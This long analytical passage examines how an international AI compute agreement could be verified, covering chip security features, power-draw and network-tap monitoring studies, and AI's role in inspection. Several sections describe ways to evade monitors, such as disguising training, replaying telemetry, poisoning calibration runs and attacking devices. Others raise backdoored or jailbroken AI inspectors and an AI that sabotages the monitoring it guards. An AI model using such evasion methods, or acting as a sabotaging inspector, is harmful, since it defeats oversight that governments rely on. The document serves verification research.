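In April 2026, Ansari rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of AI hardware. These are separate from the 20 methods for governing inference discussed earlier. The table gives examples from each readiness category. Some mechanisms fall into more than one category because a simple version is ready before a secure one.

| Readiness | Examples that depend on chip features | Other examples |
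|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | None | Cloud providers' records, site inspections, export controls |
| Near term: needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks using reply delays, attestation with existing commercial features | Chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant operation counts, attestation of whole workloads, proof of training, FlexHEGs, built-in off-switches | None |
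| Speculative | Training that starts only after several governments sign, connection limits built into chips | None |

Ansari based the ratings on published work and took the more cautious view when sources disagreed. Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available a month after Ansari's review, so location checks arguably now belong in the top row, at least for cooperative owners. The chip features most important for a treaty are still in the lower two rows.

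### When the owner attacks the chip

The owner of an AI chip can open the machine, so a government that wants to cheat is unusually hard to stop. Researchers with physical access have broken the protected-execution features of current processors. Manufacturers generally do not claim these features withstand sophisticated physical attacks, because they expect the chips to be in a trusted company's data center.

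Stronger protection would have to combine several defenses. The enclosure would have to detect drilling or opening, and the chip would have to erase its keys before an attacker reached them. The circuits would also have to mask patterns in their power use that can reveal a key, and withstand sudden voltage changes meant to make a security check fail. These defenses take up space and use power. Independent specialists would then have to spend months trying to break them.

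Ansari argues that the protection does not need to be perfect. A state with a specialized laboratory could probably alter individual chips, but altering thousands would be impractical. Attacks should also leave marks that inspectors can find, much as broken seals can reveal tampering at a nuclear site.

This argument gets weaker as training needs less compute. Suppose a laboratory needs one day to alter a chip without disabling it. Altering the 29,000 chips needed today for a 100-day training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 80 years. If the compute needed to reach the same capability fell threefold a year, then after five years the run would take about 120 H100-equivalents, which the laboratory could alter in four months. If those 120 were among a million registered chips, inspectors who opened a random sample of 1,000 would have only about an 11% chance of finding at least one.

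A government that controls a factory has an easier option, which is to add a hidden weakness to the design and manufacture thousands of chips that contain it. Baker and colleagues propose scanning finished chips and comparing their circuits with a design that both sides have examined. They list this as an unsolved research problem, along with developing open, carefully tested designs for the security features. Outside experts could check these open designs for weaknesses before chipmakers adopted them.

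### How long the old chips would matter

Firmware is the quickest part to change. Avellar and Grunewald include location checks among the methods governments could introduce in about a year. New circuits take longer because designers finish a chip long before factories produce it in quantity. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop built-in counting of operations, plus another four years for enough of the new chips to enter use. If work began at the end of 2026, the feature would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. In Ansari's pessimistic case, the leverage that comes from concentrated manufacturing is lost by about 2032, so a late start could leave too little time.

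The replacement period depends on how quickly the world's computing power grows. Suppose the total grows by a factor of g each year, every new chip has the feature, and all the old chips stay in use. After t years,

share of computing power without the feature = 1 ÷ g^t

| Years after all new chips have the feature | Total grows 1.5× a year | 2.5× a year | 3.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 40% | 29% |
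| 2 | 44% | 16% | 8% |
| 3 | 30% | 6% | 2% |
| 5 | 13% | 1% | 0.2% |

Epoch AI's recent estimate of 2.6-fold growth in a year is close to the middle column. On that trend, new chips would soon provide most computing power even if the old ones stayed in use. But this assumes that every manufacturer includes the feature. If a tenth of new computing power lacked it, the unprotected share would be about 16% after three years and would never fall below 10%.

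If every new chip had the feature from today, the 20.2 million leading chips that already exist would make up only 6% of computing power in three years, but nearly all of them could still work. If each were as fast as an H100, they could carry out about 700 of the 100-day runs at once today. With the compute needed falling threefold a year, they could train about 19,000 equally capable models at once in three years, which would make them more useful to a violator than they are now.

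Old chips will not wear out soon enough to solve this problem. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at an American computing center, where operators replaced about 0.45% a year because of hardware and memory failures. At that rate, 96% of the chips would still work after ten years, although older chips probably fail more often. Many owners will switch to newer chips to save electricity, but a violator would willingly buy the old ones.

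If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, taking four years instead of 18 months to develop the feature would leave about ten times as much unprotected computing power in existence when the first protected chips went on sale. Governments could reduce the risk by registering old chips, destroying those that owners retire, or adding separate devices such as power meters and network taps. These measures would work only for chips that governments could find.

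### Distrust and commercial resistance

China has already objected to location features in American chips. Its cybersecurity regulator asked Nvidia whether these features could serve as backdoors, or hidden ways into Chinese systems, according to TRT World. Nvidia denied it. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling* quotes the company as saying that "there is no kill switch" and that neither it nor anyone else can disable its chips remotely.

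The United States would have similar reasons to distrust Chinese chips. Whoever controls a manufacturer's master keys can certify a fake device as a genuine chip. The Chinese government could order Huawei to do this, and might suspect the US government of ordering Nvidia to do the same. A signature from a company under the other government's control is weak evidence, so each government needs a way to check the other's chips and certificates.

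Features that can shut chips down are even harder to accept. One proposal would reduce a chip to 1% of its speed when its license expired. Ansari points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites with governments' consent but cannot turn off reactors remotely. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown would prevent any one of them from disabling chips alone, though China might still refuse to depend on chips that foreign governments could disable together. An agreement that only required declarations would not need shutdown features, and leaving them out would remove one of the strongest objections.

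Chip companies have resisted mandatory tracking too. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the Chip Security Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

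Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes the industry's claim hard to defend for simple location checks, but it is not evidence that companies can make features secure enough to withstand a government that owns the chips. Nvidia also has less commercial reason to build features that secure, because its customers do not need them and some may prefer a competitor's chips without foreign tracking. Governments would probably have to pay for the research or require the features by law, years before they knew whether they would sign an agreement that used them.

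## Monitoring devices that do not rely on the chip

Built-in security features may not reach most AI chips until the 2030s, and a government would still have to trust hardware that a rival's companies designed. Separate monitoring devices avoid both problems. A technician can clamp a power meter onto a cable or put a splitter into an optical fiber without touching the chips, so these devices work with the millions of chips already in use. The inspecting government can build the meter itself and let the other side's engineers examine it.

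These devices are not ready either, and Baker and colleagues expect the strongest network taps to need redesigned hardware next to the chips. But engineers can start testing simpler versions now, without waiting for a new generation of chips.

### Recognizing training from a building's power use

In a large training run, the chips pause to exchange results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls together. A meter on the building's supply would record this rhythm. Inference usually has no steady rhythm, because users' requests start and finish at different times.

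In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a data center whose owner claims to run mainly inference but secretly trains a large model. Their program searches five-minute power recordings for a regular rise and fall in power use and tracks it as it speeds up or slows down. It detected undisguised training in at least 96% of recordings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter needs to take only two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

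An owner can try to hide the rhythm by making training less regular. The team tested eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings, and at 43 of them the program still detected training in at least 95% of recordings. The strongest disguise they found hid training in 73% of five-minute recordings. But a real run lasts for weeks, so a verifier can combine many recordings. After a day, a test with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run had caught 87% of 200 simulated runs that used this disguise. Watching longer would not catch most of the rest, because 25 of the 200 runs left too little evidence for this test ever to flag.

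Disguises also make training less efficient. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a small language model under the strongest disguise, it needed 93% more compute to learn as much as it did without one. Another disguise required 267% more, and within six hours the test had detected every run that used it. If large models also needed 93% more compute, a 100-day run that normally takes 10^26 FLOP would require about 56,000 H100s instead of 29,000. A rich state might accept that, but it would have more chips to account for.

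An alarm does not prove that anyone trained a model. The team also simulated five other loads with a similar rhythm, including inference requests sent at regular intervals, and three classification rules each misclassified all five as training at least 97% of the time. Energy storage between the chips and the meter could flatten the signal, and some owners may install it to help the electricity grid. The verifier would then need a meter closer to the chips.

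### Probes on individual chips

A probe on the cable that powers a single chip records far more detail. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped one to the power cable of an Nvidia H200 and measured the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran one of 17 open-weight models or did one of 25 other kinds of work. Their program told training, inference and other work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was the chip updating the model's parameters, which never happens in inference.

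They then recorded 680 examples of training under four disguises. To simulate a violator using an unfamiliar disguise, they tested the program on each disguise after giving it examples of only the other three. It detected at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises and between 48% and 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule that checks for the parameter update raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

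*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that needs no examples of training. The verifier records the chip's supply current while the chip does its declared work, and later flags anything that looks different. In 23 hours of recordings from one H200, the method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples of training, including training disguised in five ways. It also detected all 188 short training sessions hidden between periods of inference, typically within three seconds.

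The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is not enough to estimate a rate, but if each of 100,000 chips caused one that often, inspectors would get about 11,000 an hour. They would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips behaving alike, as they would in a large training run.

The initial recording is the weak point, because the owner controls the chip while the verifier makes the recording. When Kimpson added 18 samples of training to 340 samples of declared work, the monitor completely missed the hidden run that most resembled inference, and there was no sign that it had stopped working. Inspectors would have to watch the initial recording closely, repeat it on several days and test the monitor later with training they know about. They would also need to record every kind of work the owner declares, which could be slow at a site that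 serves many models.

### Using the chip's own readings

Chips already report telemetry, which includes their power use, temperature and activity. For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. Their program distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, though it detected only 43% to 87% of the hardest disguised workloads.

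Telemetry needs no new equipment, but the verifier has to trust the chip and its software. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an owner could replay old readings from permitted work during a hidden run. Telemetry is therefore better suited to a cloud company watching its customers, who do not control the underlying machine. It could help catch the customer in Ball's example who splits a run among several data centers. An outside power meter could also check part of what a chip reports. Rahman and Tajdari used a smart plug to do this for 49 workloads on a desktop computer.

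| Study | Signal | Tested on | Undisguised training | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari (June) | Chip's own readings | Nine types of chip | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp (September) | Current to one chip | One H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected; at least 98% with the extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues (October) | Power supply of a whole site | Simulation | At least 96% detected | 27% in five minutes; 87% in a day |
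| Kimpson (November) | Current to one chip | One H200 | At least 99.9% detected | At least 99.9% detected |

### Estimating how much a chip has computed

A verifier who enforces a threshold must know how much computing took place as well as what kind. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that an electricity meter alone is a poor way to measure the amount, because some operations use much more energy than others. On an Nvidia A100, the most energy-intensive operations measured used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive, mainly because number formats differ in precision.

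An owner can exploit this uncertainty. The most computation that an energy reading leaves room for is

hidden operations = (uncertainty in energy of declared work + uncertainty in background energy) ÷ energy of the cheapest hidden operation

The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. The team expressed hidden work as a share of what the chip could do at top speed in the declared number format. In the worst case, a verifier who knew only the total energy and that format could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of this capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format. For this worst case, the team assumed that the hidden operations only multiply zeros, which would be useless to a violator. In an actual test, the team hid work equal to 41% of capacity by matching the total energy of an honest run.

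Re-running the declared work to find out how much energy it should use lowers the upper limit of the range to 34%. The limit falls to 5.9% if the verifier can also assume that hidden operations use as much energy as those of a real language model and that the chip was not cold when the measurement began. But both figures depend on knowing the chip's clock speed, and no method for checking that speed is ready to use. If the verifier doesn't know the clock speed, re-running the work hardly lowers the limit.

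Even a hidden share of 5.9% would be too much at a large site. At top speed, 100,000 H100s could perform about 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, so the hidden share could be 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for nearly two runs at the threshold in the imagined US-China agreement. This is a rough illustration, because Kimpson and colleagues measured single A100s and have no formula for a whole data center.

### Copying network traffic

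A passive splitter copies the data in an optical fiber by diverting a little of the light, without interrupting the transmission. The owner would not want to hand over secret models or customers' messages, so the verifier should receive only digital fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from the data that would change if the data changed.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed such a system for everything that enters or leaves a data center. It would work as follows:

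1. All traffic passes through a device that removes places to hide a message, such as unused fields and the exact timing of data packets.
2. The device calculates fingerprints and sends only these to the verifier.
3. The owner stores the original data.
4. The verifier later picks fingerprints at random. The owner sends the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it against the declared work without showing it to the inspectors.

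The device does not need a processor that both governments trust, because each government supplies the parts it depends on and can use splitters to check what the other's parts are sending. When the device needs random numbers, both governments contribute to them so that neither can choose the result.

The verifier needs surprisingly few checks:

chance of finding a false record = 1 − (1 − share of records that are false)^(number of checks)

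If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 records at random will find at least one false record 96% of the time, however much traffic there is. Cankaya and colleagues have not built a demonstration device, but they expect one to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

The system is meant to stop a violator from getting the results of hidden work out of the building. It does not directly stop the work, and it fails if the building has another connection or someone carries out a disk. Data could also leak through small unpredictable variations in a model's answers. At a site with 200,000 chips, this leak could in the worst case reach 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making inference exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage, and DeepSeek has published software for that purpose.

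A verifier would learn more about the work itself from taps between chips. The test of interconnect limits described earlier distinguished training from inference by the amount of traffic alone. Baker and colleagues want to use the copied data and programs to confirm that a cluster ran only the declared work. They list the analysis needed for this as an unsolved problem.

### Re-running a sample of the work

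Some claims are easiest to check by repeating the work. In Shavit's method, described earlier, the chips' firmware records snapshots of a training run, but the chips' owner could save the snapshots instead and give the verifier a fingerprint of each. A cluster guarded by both governments would then start from a randomly chosen snapshot, repeat the training up to the next one with the declared program and data, and check that the results match.

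The trusted cluster can be much smaller than the original. Repeating 0.1% of a 100-day run on 29,000 H100s would keep only 29 H100s busy for 100 days.

Exact comparison is difficult because chips round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Cankaya and colleagues report that inference is already exactly repeatable on the same hardware with the same software and settings. A trusted cluster might therefore need the same type of chip as the site it checks, such as Huawei chips for a Chinese site. Baker and colleagues add that verifiers still need ways to recognize programs and data designed to pass the test dishonestly.

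A successful re-run shows that the declared work took place, but the same chips could also have done other work. To rule that out, the verifier has to account for the rest of the chips' time.

### Accounting for the chip-hours

The three methods fit together in one calculation:

unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − chip-hours the declared work needed − idle chip-hours

Re-running samples of the declared work shows how long it should have taken. Power meters show when chips were idle, and network taps show which chips were working together. To hide a training run, the owner would have to make all these records consistent with one false account.

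Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s. Over 90 days they provide 216 million chip-hours, and a run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 69 million of them. An account that covers all but 6% of the chip-hours leaves 13 million unexplained, too few for the run. But if the compute needed for the same capability falls threefold a year, 13 million will be enough after about a year and a half. After three years the run would need only 2.6 million chip-hours, or 1.2% of the total, so the account would have to be about five times as accurate. If the site also grew, the account would have to be more accurate still.

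An owner could also exaggerate how long its declared work took. If it claims 100 hours for work that it can do in 80, it can use the other 20 for something else. The verifier must know how fast the work could have run, which Baker and colleagues list as another open problem. Testing on a small trusted cluster may not be enough to determine this, because a small cluster does not reproduce the delays of a very large one.

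### How far the methods have come since 2023

Shavit's 2023 proposal, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, relied on the chips' own records. By late 2026, researchers had working probes that do not depend on the chip's reports, and had tested the probes against people trying to fool them. Kimpson looked for earlier experiments that compared declared work with signals recorded outside the chip while the owner was trying to hide something, and found none.

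But the results in the table do not form a trend. The November experiment left out the disguise that worked best in the June and September studies, so its near-perfect score does not show that anyone has overcome it. Much of the evidence also comes from a small group. Three of the power studies have Baker or Kulp as a co-author, and the two proposed the six layers of verification together. Both H200 experiments used equipment from the same company. Harack and colleagues' estimate of five years of serious effort still seems reasonable.

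The hardest conditions remain untested in these studies:

- *Real data centers.* Kimpson and colleagues had to use simulated power data because companies keep measurements of whole facilities secret. They checked their model of inference against published descriptions but not against real recordings.
- *Frontier scale.* Kimpson used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than DeepSeek-V3.
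- *Mixed workloads.* A site with permission to fine-tune models or train small ones would produce training signals legitimately. A verifier would have to work out which run caused each signal and how large it was.
- *State adversaries.* A government could spend years designing disguises against a known detector. Rahman and Tajdari went through five rounds of improving the disguises and the detector in turn, but a state could put far more people and money into the task.
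- *New training methods.* The building-level detector looks for chips that work in step. Methods such as DiLoCo let distant sites work more independently, although the chips within each site may keep their rhythm. Reinforcement learning could be harder to recognize, because most of its computation resembles inference.

### Why they help only at known facilities

Someone has to install these devices, so they can monitor only chips the verifier already knows about. Baker and colleagues treat checking known data centers and ruling out hidden ones as separate goals, and meters and taps help only with the first. As monitoring at declared sites improves, a violator has more reason to train elsewhere. If a government kept enough chips for a violation off the registry, even perfect monitoring of every declared site would not reveal them.

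## AI as a tool for monitoring and for concealment

Meters and taps produce more data than human inspectors could read. AI systems could analyze that data and help search for hidden sites. A violator could use the same systems to falsify records, look for flaws in monitoring devices, and train a dangerous model with fewer chips and people.

### Searching for hidden sites

An analyst looking for an undeclared data center has to compare satellite images with permits, power records, chip sales and job advertisements. AI could do this for a whole country. So far researchers have demonstrated only parts of the job, such as finding sites above 10 megawatts with the satellite classifier. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes that intelligence agencies search financial records for chip rentals and hiring. They could also monitor published AI research, much as the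 International Atomic Energy Agency collects scientific papers for its inspections.

The main benefit of using AI for monitoring would be fewer false alarms. In the earlier hypothetical search of a million buildings, the program wrongly flagged a thousand. If an automated check of trade and power records cleared 95% of those, inspectors would have 50 buildings to visit. But the same check might also clear the hidden site if its owner had bought the chips through a front company. Better analysis also cannot recover a signal that isn't in the data. From above, a building that holds a hundred chips cooled by an ordinary air conditioner looks like any other small business.

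AI could save even more labor at known sites. Two hundred security cameras record 4,800 hours of footage a day, and watching all of it would take 600 people, each watching one screen for eight hours. A program that passed on only the most suspicious 0.1% would leave about five hours to watch. Scher and Thiergart propose this use and suggest that drones from several countries follow chips and lithography machines in transit.

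### Checking code, requests and records

Scher proposes that AI developers submit all their code, experiment logs and research documents to an AI reviewer. The reviewer would report only its finding, for example that a program contains a new training algorithm, so foreign inspectors would not see the code. Companies already use AI code reviewers such as Claude Code Review and Cursor Bugbot, but these mostly look for bugs that the owner wants to fix. A treaty reviewer would have to work against an owner who wants to fool it. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the owner had submitted everything.

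Another proposal is to screen the requests people send to AI models, which AI companies already do to catch prohibited uses. According to Scher, adding AI research to the prohibited uses would be fairly easy, but proving to outsiders that the screening covers every chip would be hard.

The screening program could miss most forbidden requests and still be useful, as Scher and Thiergart point out, because a serious violation takes many requests:

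chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − share caught)^(number of requests)

If a program has an independent 1% chance of catching each forbidden request, it has a 99% chance of catching at least one of 500 such requests. But if the violator finds a phrasing that the program always misses, all 500 get through. False alarms are a problem too. If the program wrongly flagged 0.1% of a million legitimate requests a day, somebody would have to review a thousand private requests daily without leaking them.

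Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 how much research several such tools would need.

| Proposed use of AI | Estimated research time | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Screening a model's inputs and outputs | 1–2 years | Making sure every request passes through the screen |
| Analyzing secret data and reporting only a harmless result | 1–4 years | Models capable enough for the job may not be trustworthy |
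| Keeping logs of what AI systems do in chip and algorithm development | 1–5 years | Covering every AI system in use |
| Training models to refuse to help break treaties | 1–100 years, with a question mark | The owner can retrain the model |

Scher also describes comparing all training code at declared sites with known methods, which could expose a violation even if inspectors missed the forbidden research itself. A violator might develop a new training method on a few hidden chips and then want to use it on a large declared cluster, where reviewers would see that it matched no known method. The check would not help if the violator had enough hidden chips for the full training run.

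AI also makes false records easier to produce. A violator could generate months of consistent logs, code changes and research notes that would once have taken a large team to write. These forgeries would help most where inspectors have only documents, and much less where network taps have already sent the verifier digital fingerprints of the original data, because the owner cannot rewrite a record without changing its fingerprint. Cankaya adds in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (working paper, June 2026) that inspectors could re-examine old records with newer software. A forger would therefore have to guess what future programs will be able to detect. These judgments are based on reasoning about how the records work, not on an experiment with AI-written forgeries.

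### Flaws in the monitoring devices

Governments could use AI to look for security flaws in a monitoring device before installing it, and a violator could use AI to look for any they missed. The AISI tests described earlier show that current models can find and exploit software flaws, and that freely downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones, so both sides would have capable tools.

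A simple model shows what decides the contest. Suppose a device starts with n flaws. Testers find and fix each one before installation with probability d, and an attacker finds each remaining flaw with probability p. If these chances are independent,

chance that the attacker finds a usable flaw = 1 − (1 − p × (1 − d))^n

The values below are made up.

| Situation | n | d | p | Attacker's chance |
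|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current tools on both sides | 20 | 90% | 50% | 64% |
| Both sides get better tools before installation | 20 | 99% | 90% | 17% |
| Better tools arrive after installation, and nobody can repair the device | 20 | 90% | 90% | 85% |
| The same, but for a simpler device | 2 | 90% | 90% | 17% |

In this example, better AI helps the monitors if they can use it before installation and helps the attacker if it arrives afterward. Software can be repaired quickly, but circuits usually have to be replaced. Cankaya therefore recommends network taps that do very little and that nobody can reprogram, because such devices have few flaws to find.

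A violator could practice attacks in secret on a copy of the device. But a failed attack on the real device could expose the cheating if inspectors notice it. The violator also has to keep the device producing believable data, since a break in the data would alert inspectors. The risk of exposure is a weaker deterrent if the violator can plausibly blame a failed attack on a malfunction.

AI might also speed up the design of monitoring devices, but they would still have to be manufactured, installed and jointly tested. Harack and colleagues expect five years of effort. If design took two of those years and the other steps took three, designing four times faster would save only a year and a half. AI would probably speed up a violator's research on algorithms more, because that research has fewer such delays and developers can use a better training method in their next run.

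### Research with fewer chips and fewer people

Much research on algorithms already needs little hardware. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett that found developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

If AI systems did this research around the clock, the compute needed for a violation could fall faster. In the earlier example, monitors have an eightfold head start and halve the size of the smallest site they can detect every three years. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, that head start is gone in about 2.4 years. If it falls ninefold a year, the head start is gone in about 1.1 years. The speedup may be smaller, because ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, and developers need many more chips to find out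 which ideas work at large scale. How much a shortage of chips would slow automated research is not publicly known. In June 2026 Scher wrote that people were still important in AI research but that this would probably change substantially within several years.

Automation would also weaken whistleblowing and intelligence gathering, which Scher considers the most effective methods against secret projects. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to frontier AI research, few enough for intelligence agencies to watch the most important ones. Once AI can do the research itself, a violator would no longer need these people, only compute.

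How much a violator can hide a project by replacing researchers with AI depends on how many other people the project employs. Suppose again that each person has a 1% chance of reporting it. With 300 researchers and 200 technicians, the project has less than a 1% chance of staying secret. If AI replaces all but ten of the researchers, the chance rises only to 12%, because 200 technicians still know about it. If the project also shrinks to a site that ten technicians can run, the chance is 82%. Automation is therefore most useful to a violator who also needs few chips, and so few technicians.

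Criminal penalties would also become less effective if AI systems did the research, because the threat of prison does not deter an AI system. Scher guesses that a government ban on frontier AI research would reduce the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, partly because most people obey the law. Developers could train models to refuse to do forbidden research, but a government that has a model's parameters can remove the refusal with further training, as researchers did with Llama 2 for less than $200.

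Automating research at declared sites could help inspectors, because they could record everything the AI systems doing the research read and write. Monitoring a person that closely would raise far more legal and moral objections. Better lie detection might also make interviews with the remaining staff more useful, though scientists have not established that today's polygraphs are reliable for screening.

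### Would highly capable AI make verification ineffective?

Scher and Thiergart worry that governments will agree to restrict AI only after it has become as capable as human experts. By then, they argue, many mechanisms designed for today's threats would probably fail. According to a security study they cite, the most dangerous hacking operations today involve roughly 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Few governments can mount such an operation. With expert-level AI, it might instead use 100,000 AI agents.

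Running 100,000 agents would take about 1,250 H100s, by the rough calculation used earlier for a million agents. A site that small is hard to find from above, so the attack on the verification system could run on hidden chips.

AI could also weaken the assumptions behind a chip registry. A superintelligent system might invent a way to make advanced chips outside the factories that inspectors watch, or help break the cryptography that protects signed records. Monitors could use AI to strengthen their own methods, but they could not quickly replace hardware already installed in thousands of buildings. The AI guarding the monitoring system might also have its own goals and sabotage the system.

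Scher and Thiergart conclude that designing a system today to withstand superintelligence is probably futile. This is a reason to expect any given system to become ineffective eventually, but it may still be useful until then. An agreement that slowed the development of such AI would also keep its own monitoring equipment useful for longer.

### Can two rivals share an AI inspector?

An AI inspector could examine a country's secrets and report only whether the country had broken the rules. Scher and Thiergart suggest that two governments jointly build an "evaluations bot" to test each other's models in a secure data center. Both governments might trust the bot because they had helped design it.

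Designing the bot jointly may not be enough to make it trustworthy. Scientists cannot yet inspect a model well enough to rule out a hidden instruction, such as one to approve any file that contains a certain phrase. Re-running parts of the bot's training would confirm which data was used, but one government might have planted corrupted examples in that data. The inspected country might also find a jailbreak, an input that makes a model ignore its rules.

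Cankaya proposes using two sets of computers, one trusted by each government, instead of a single shared machine. As in the fingerprinting system described earlier, the owner supplies the data behind randomly chosen fingerprints. Both sets of computers, in an isolated room at the site, then re-run the declared work and screen it for violations. If their verdicts agree, a minimal result leaves the room, and both governments can check the outgoing signal. If they disagree, no result leaves and an investigation begins.

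Neither government has to trust the other's AI, because a cheating owner that programmed its own computer to approve everything would only turn a guilty verdict into a disagreement.

Two different AI models will sometimes disagree even when nobody is cheating. If they judged 10,000 samples a day and differed on one in a thousand, there would be ten disagreements to investigate each day, and a real violation could get lost among them. If both computers ran the same model, they would nearly always agree, but both governments would then have to trust that model. The design therefore works best for questions with exact answers, such as whether re-running a program gives the recorded result. It is less suited to judging whether research is dangerous, which is where an AI inspector would be most useful. Cankaya presents the system as a draft for others to criticize, so nobody should rely on it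 yet.

### Better analysis can make access harder to agree

Even a perfect inspector might be unwelcome. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an August article in War on the Rocks, considers an agreement much like the imagined one, in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. He argues that better monitoring technology could make it harder to conclude:

1. Inspectors collect data to check the declarations.
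2. AI extracts other information from the same data, such as how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are.
3. The inspected government fears this and shares less.
4. Less data leaves more doubt about whether it is complying.
5. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, which increases the original fear.

The inspected government also has to consider what its rival might learn by analyzing stored data with future AI systems, because a record that seems harmless in 2027 may be revealing in 2032.

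Daley identifies a real risk but doesn't measure it. Rival governments already analyze satellite images, hiring and scientific papers, and AI will help them do so with or without a treaty. An agreement adds to the risk only if it reveals more than they would learn anyway. It could reveal a lot more, because an accurate daily record of chip use might confirm what they had only guessed from outside. Fear of espionage also helped prevent a complete nuclear test ban in 1963, when the technology for analyzing the data was far weaker.

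### How much a yes or no gives away

One way to protect secrets is to give inspectors only narrow answers. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) is optimistic that new tools could make AI governance credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets.

Narrow answers do protect the largest secrets. A yes or no carries at most one bit of information, so copying a one-terabyte model through 10,000 answers a day would take about two million years. The real rate would be lower still, because almost every answer would be the same:

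average bits per answer = −q × log₂(q) − (1 − q) × log₂(1 − q)

Here q is the share of answers that report a problem. If q is one in a thousand, each answer carries about 0.011 bits on average, so 10,000 answers carry about 114 bits, or roughly 14 letters of text.

But a few bits can reveal whether a particular building does military work. Cankaya notes that a dishonest inspector's computer could send one bit by deliberately causing a fault, so the governments would have to agree on a maximum number of faults. The stream of fingerprints could also show when a site is busy, unless the equipment sent them at a constant rate.

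Longer answers risk disclosing more. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyzes oversight in which AI systems question each other, and finds that even accurate transcripts can gradually disclose a lot of hidden information. Ending an exchange early can also disclose information. Limiting the length or precision of answers might reduce disclosure, but it could make the verdicts less accurate.

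Ideally, a quick check would reveal only whether a claim is true. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) cites research showing that quick checks have fundamental limits for some computations that rely on an outside source of answers, even when nothing has to be kept secret. Cankaya's main design avoids needing such proofs by re-running samples, but it requires building secure rooms and extra computers.

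How much the answers reveal depends as much on the choice of questions as on the length of the answers. Answering "Did this run exceed 10^26 FLOP?" reveals little beyond what the agreement requires, but answering "Does this model help design weapons?" may directly reveal a military secret. Governments could fix the list of questions in advance, but they would lose some of the benefit of re-examining old records as AI and the rules change.

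Daley wants monitoring systems that let the inspected country verify exactly what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He reports that researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this works for a whole system facing a hostile state. Narrow answers also do little about the last step in his argument, because a skeptical legislator who sees only the word "compliant" has no evidence to examine and may demand more access anyway.

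### When each side would gain more

AI would help the monitors most if a registry covered nearly all chips. Any AI systems a violator used to do research would then have to run on machines whose work inspectors could sample, and they would leave more complete records than human researchers do. The monitors would also need to collect fingerprints of the data from the start, use simple devices, and test those devices before installation by attacking them with the best available AI. Leaving the original data with its owner would limit what a rival could learn from it later.

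AI would help a violator most if the violator had about a thousand unregistered chips and a model that could run on them and do good research. A small staff could then improve the violator's algorithms while inspectors closely monitored its declared sites and found nothing wrong. Better analysis of satellite images probably wouldn't reveal the hidden site, because a site that small looks too ordinary. For the next few years, AI will therefore probably make declared sites easier to check and small hidden projects harder to find.

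## How verification changed in nuclear and chemical arms control

Verification in nuclear and chemical arms control has also become easier in some ways and harder in others. Since the 1950s, better seismology has made nuclear tests much harder to hide, while the gas centrifuge has made uranium enrichment easier to hide. The United States and Russia opened their missile bases to each other's inspectors and later closed them again. By 2023, governments had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, but Syria had not declared everything.

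### Nuclear tests: three inspections or seven

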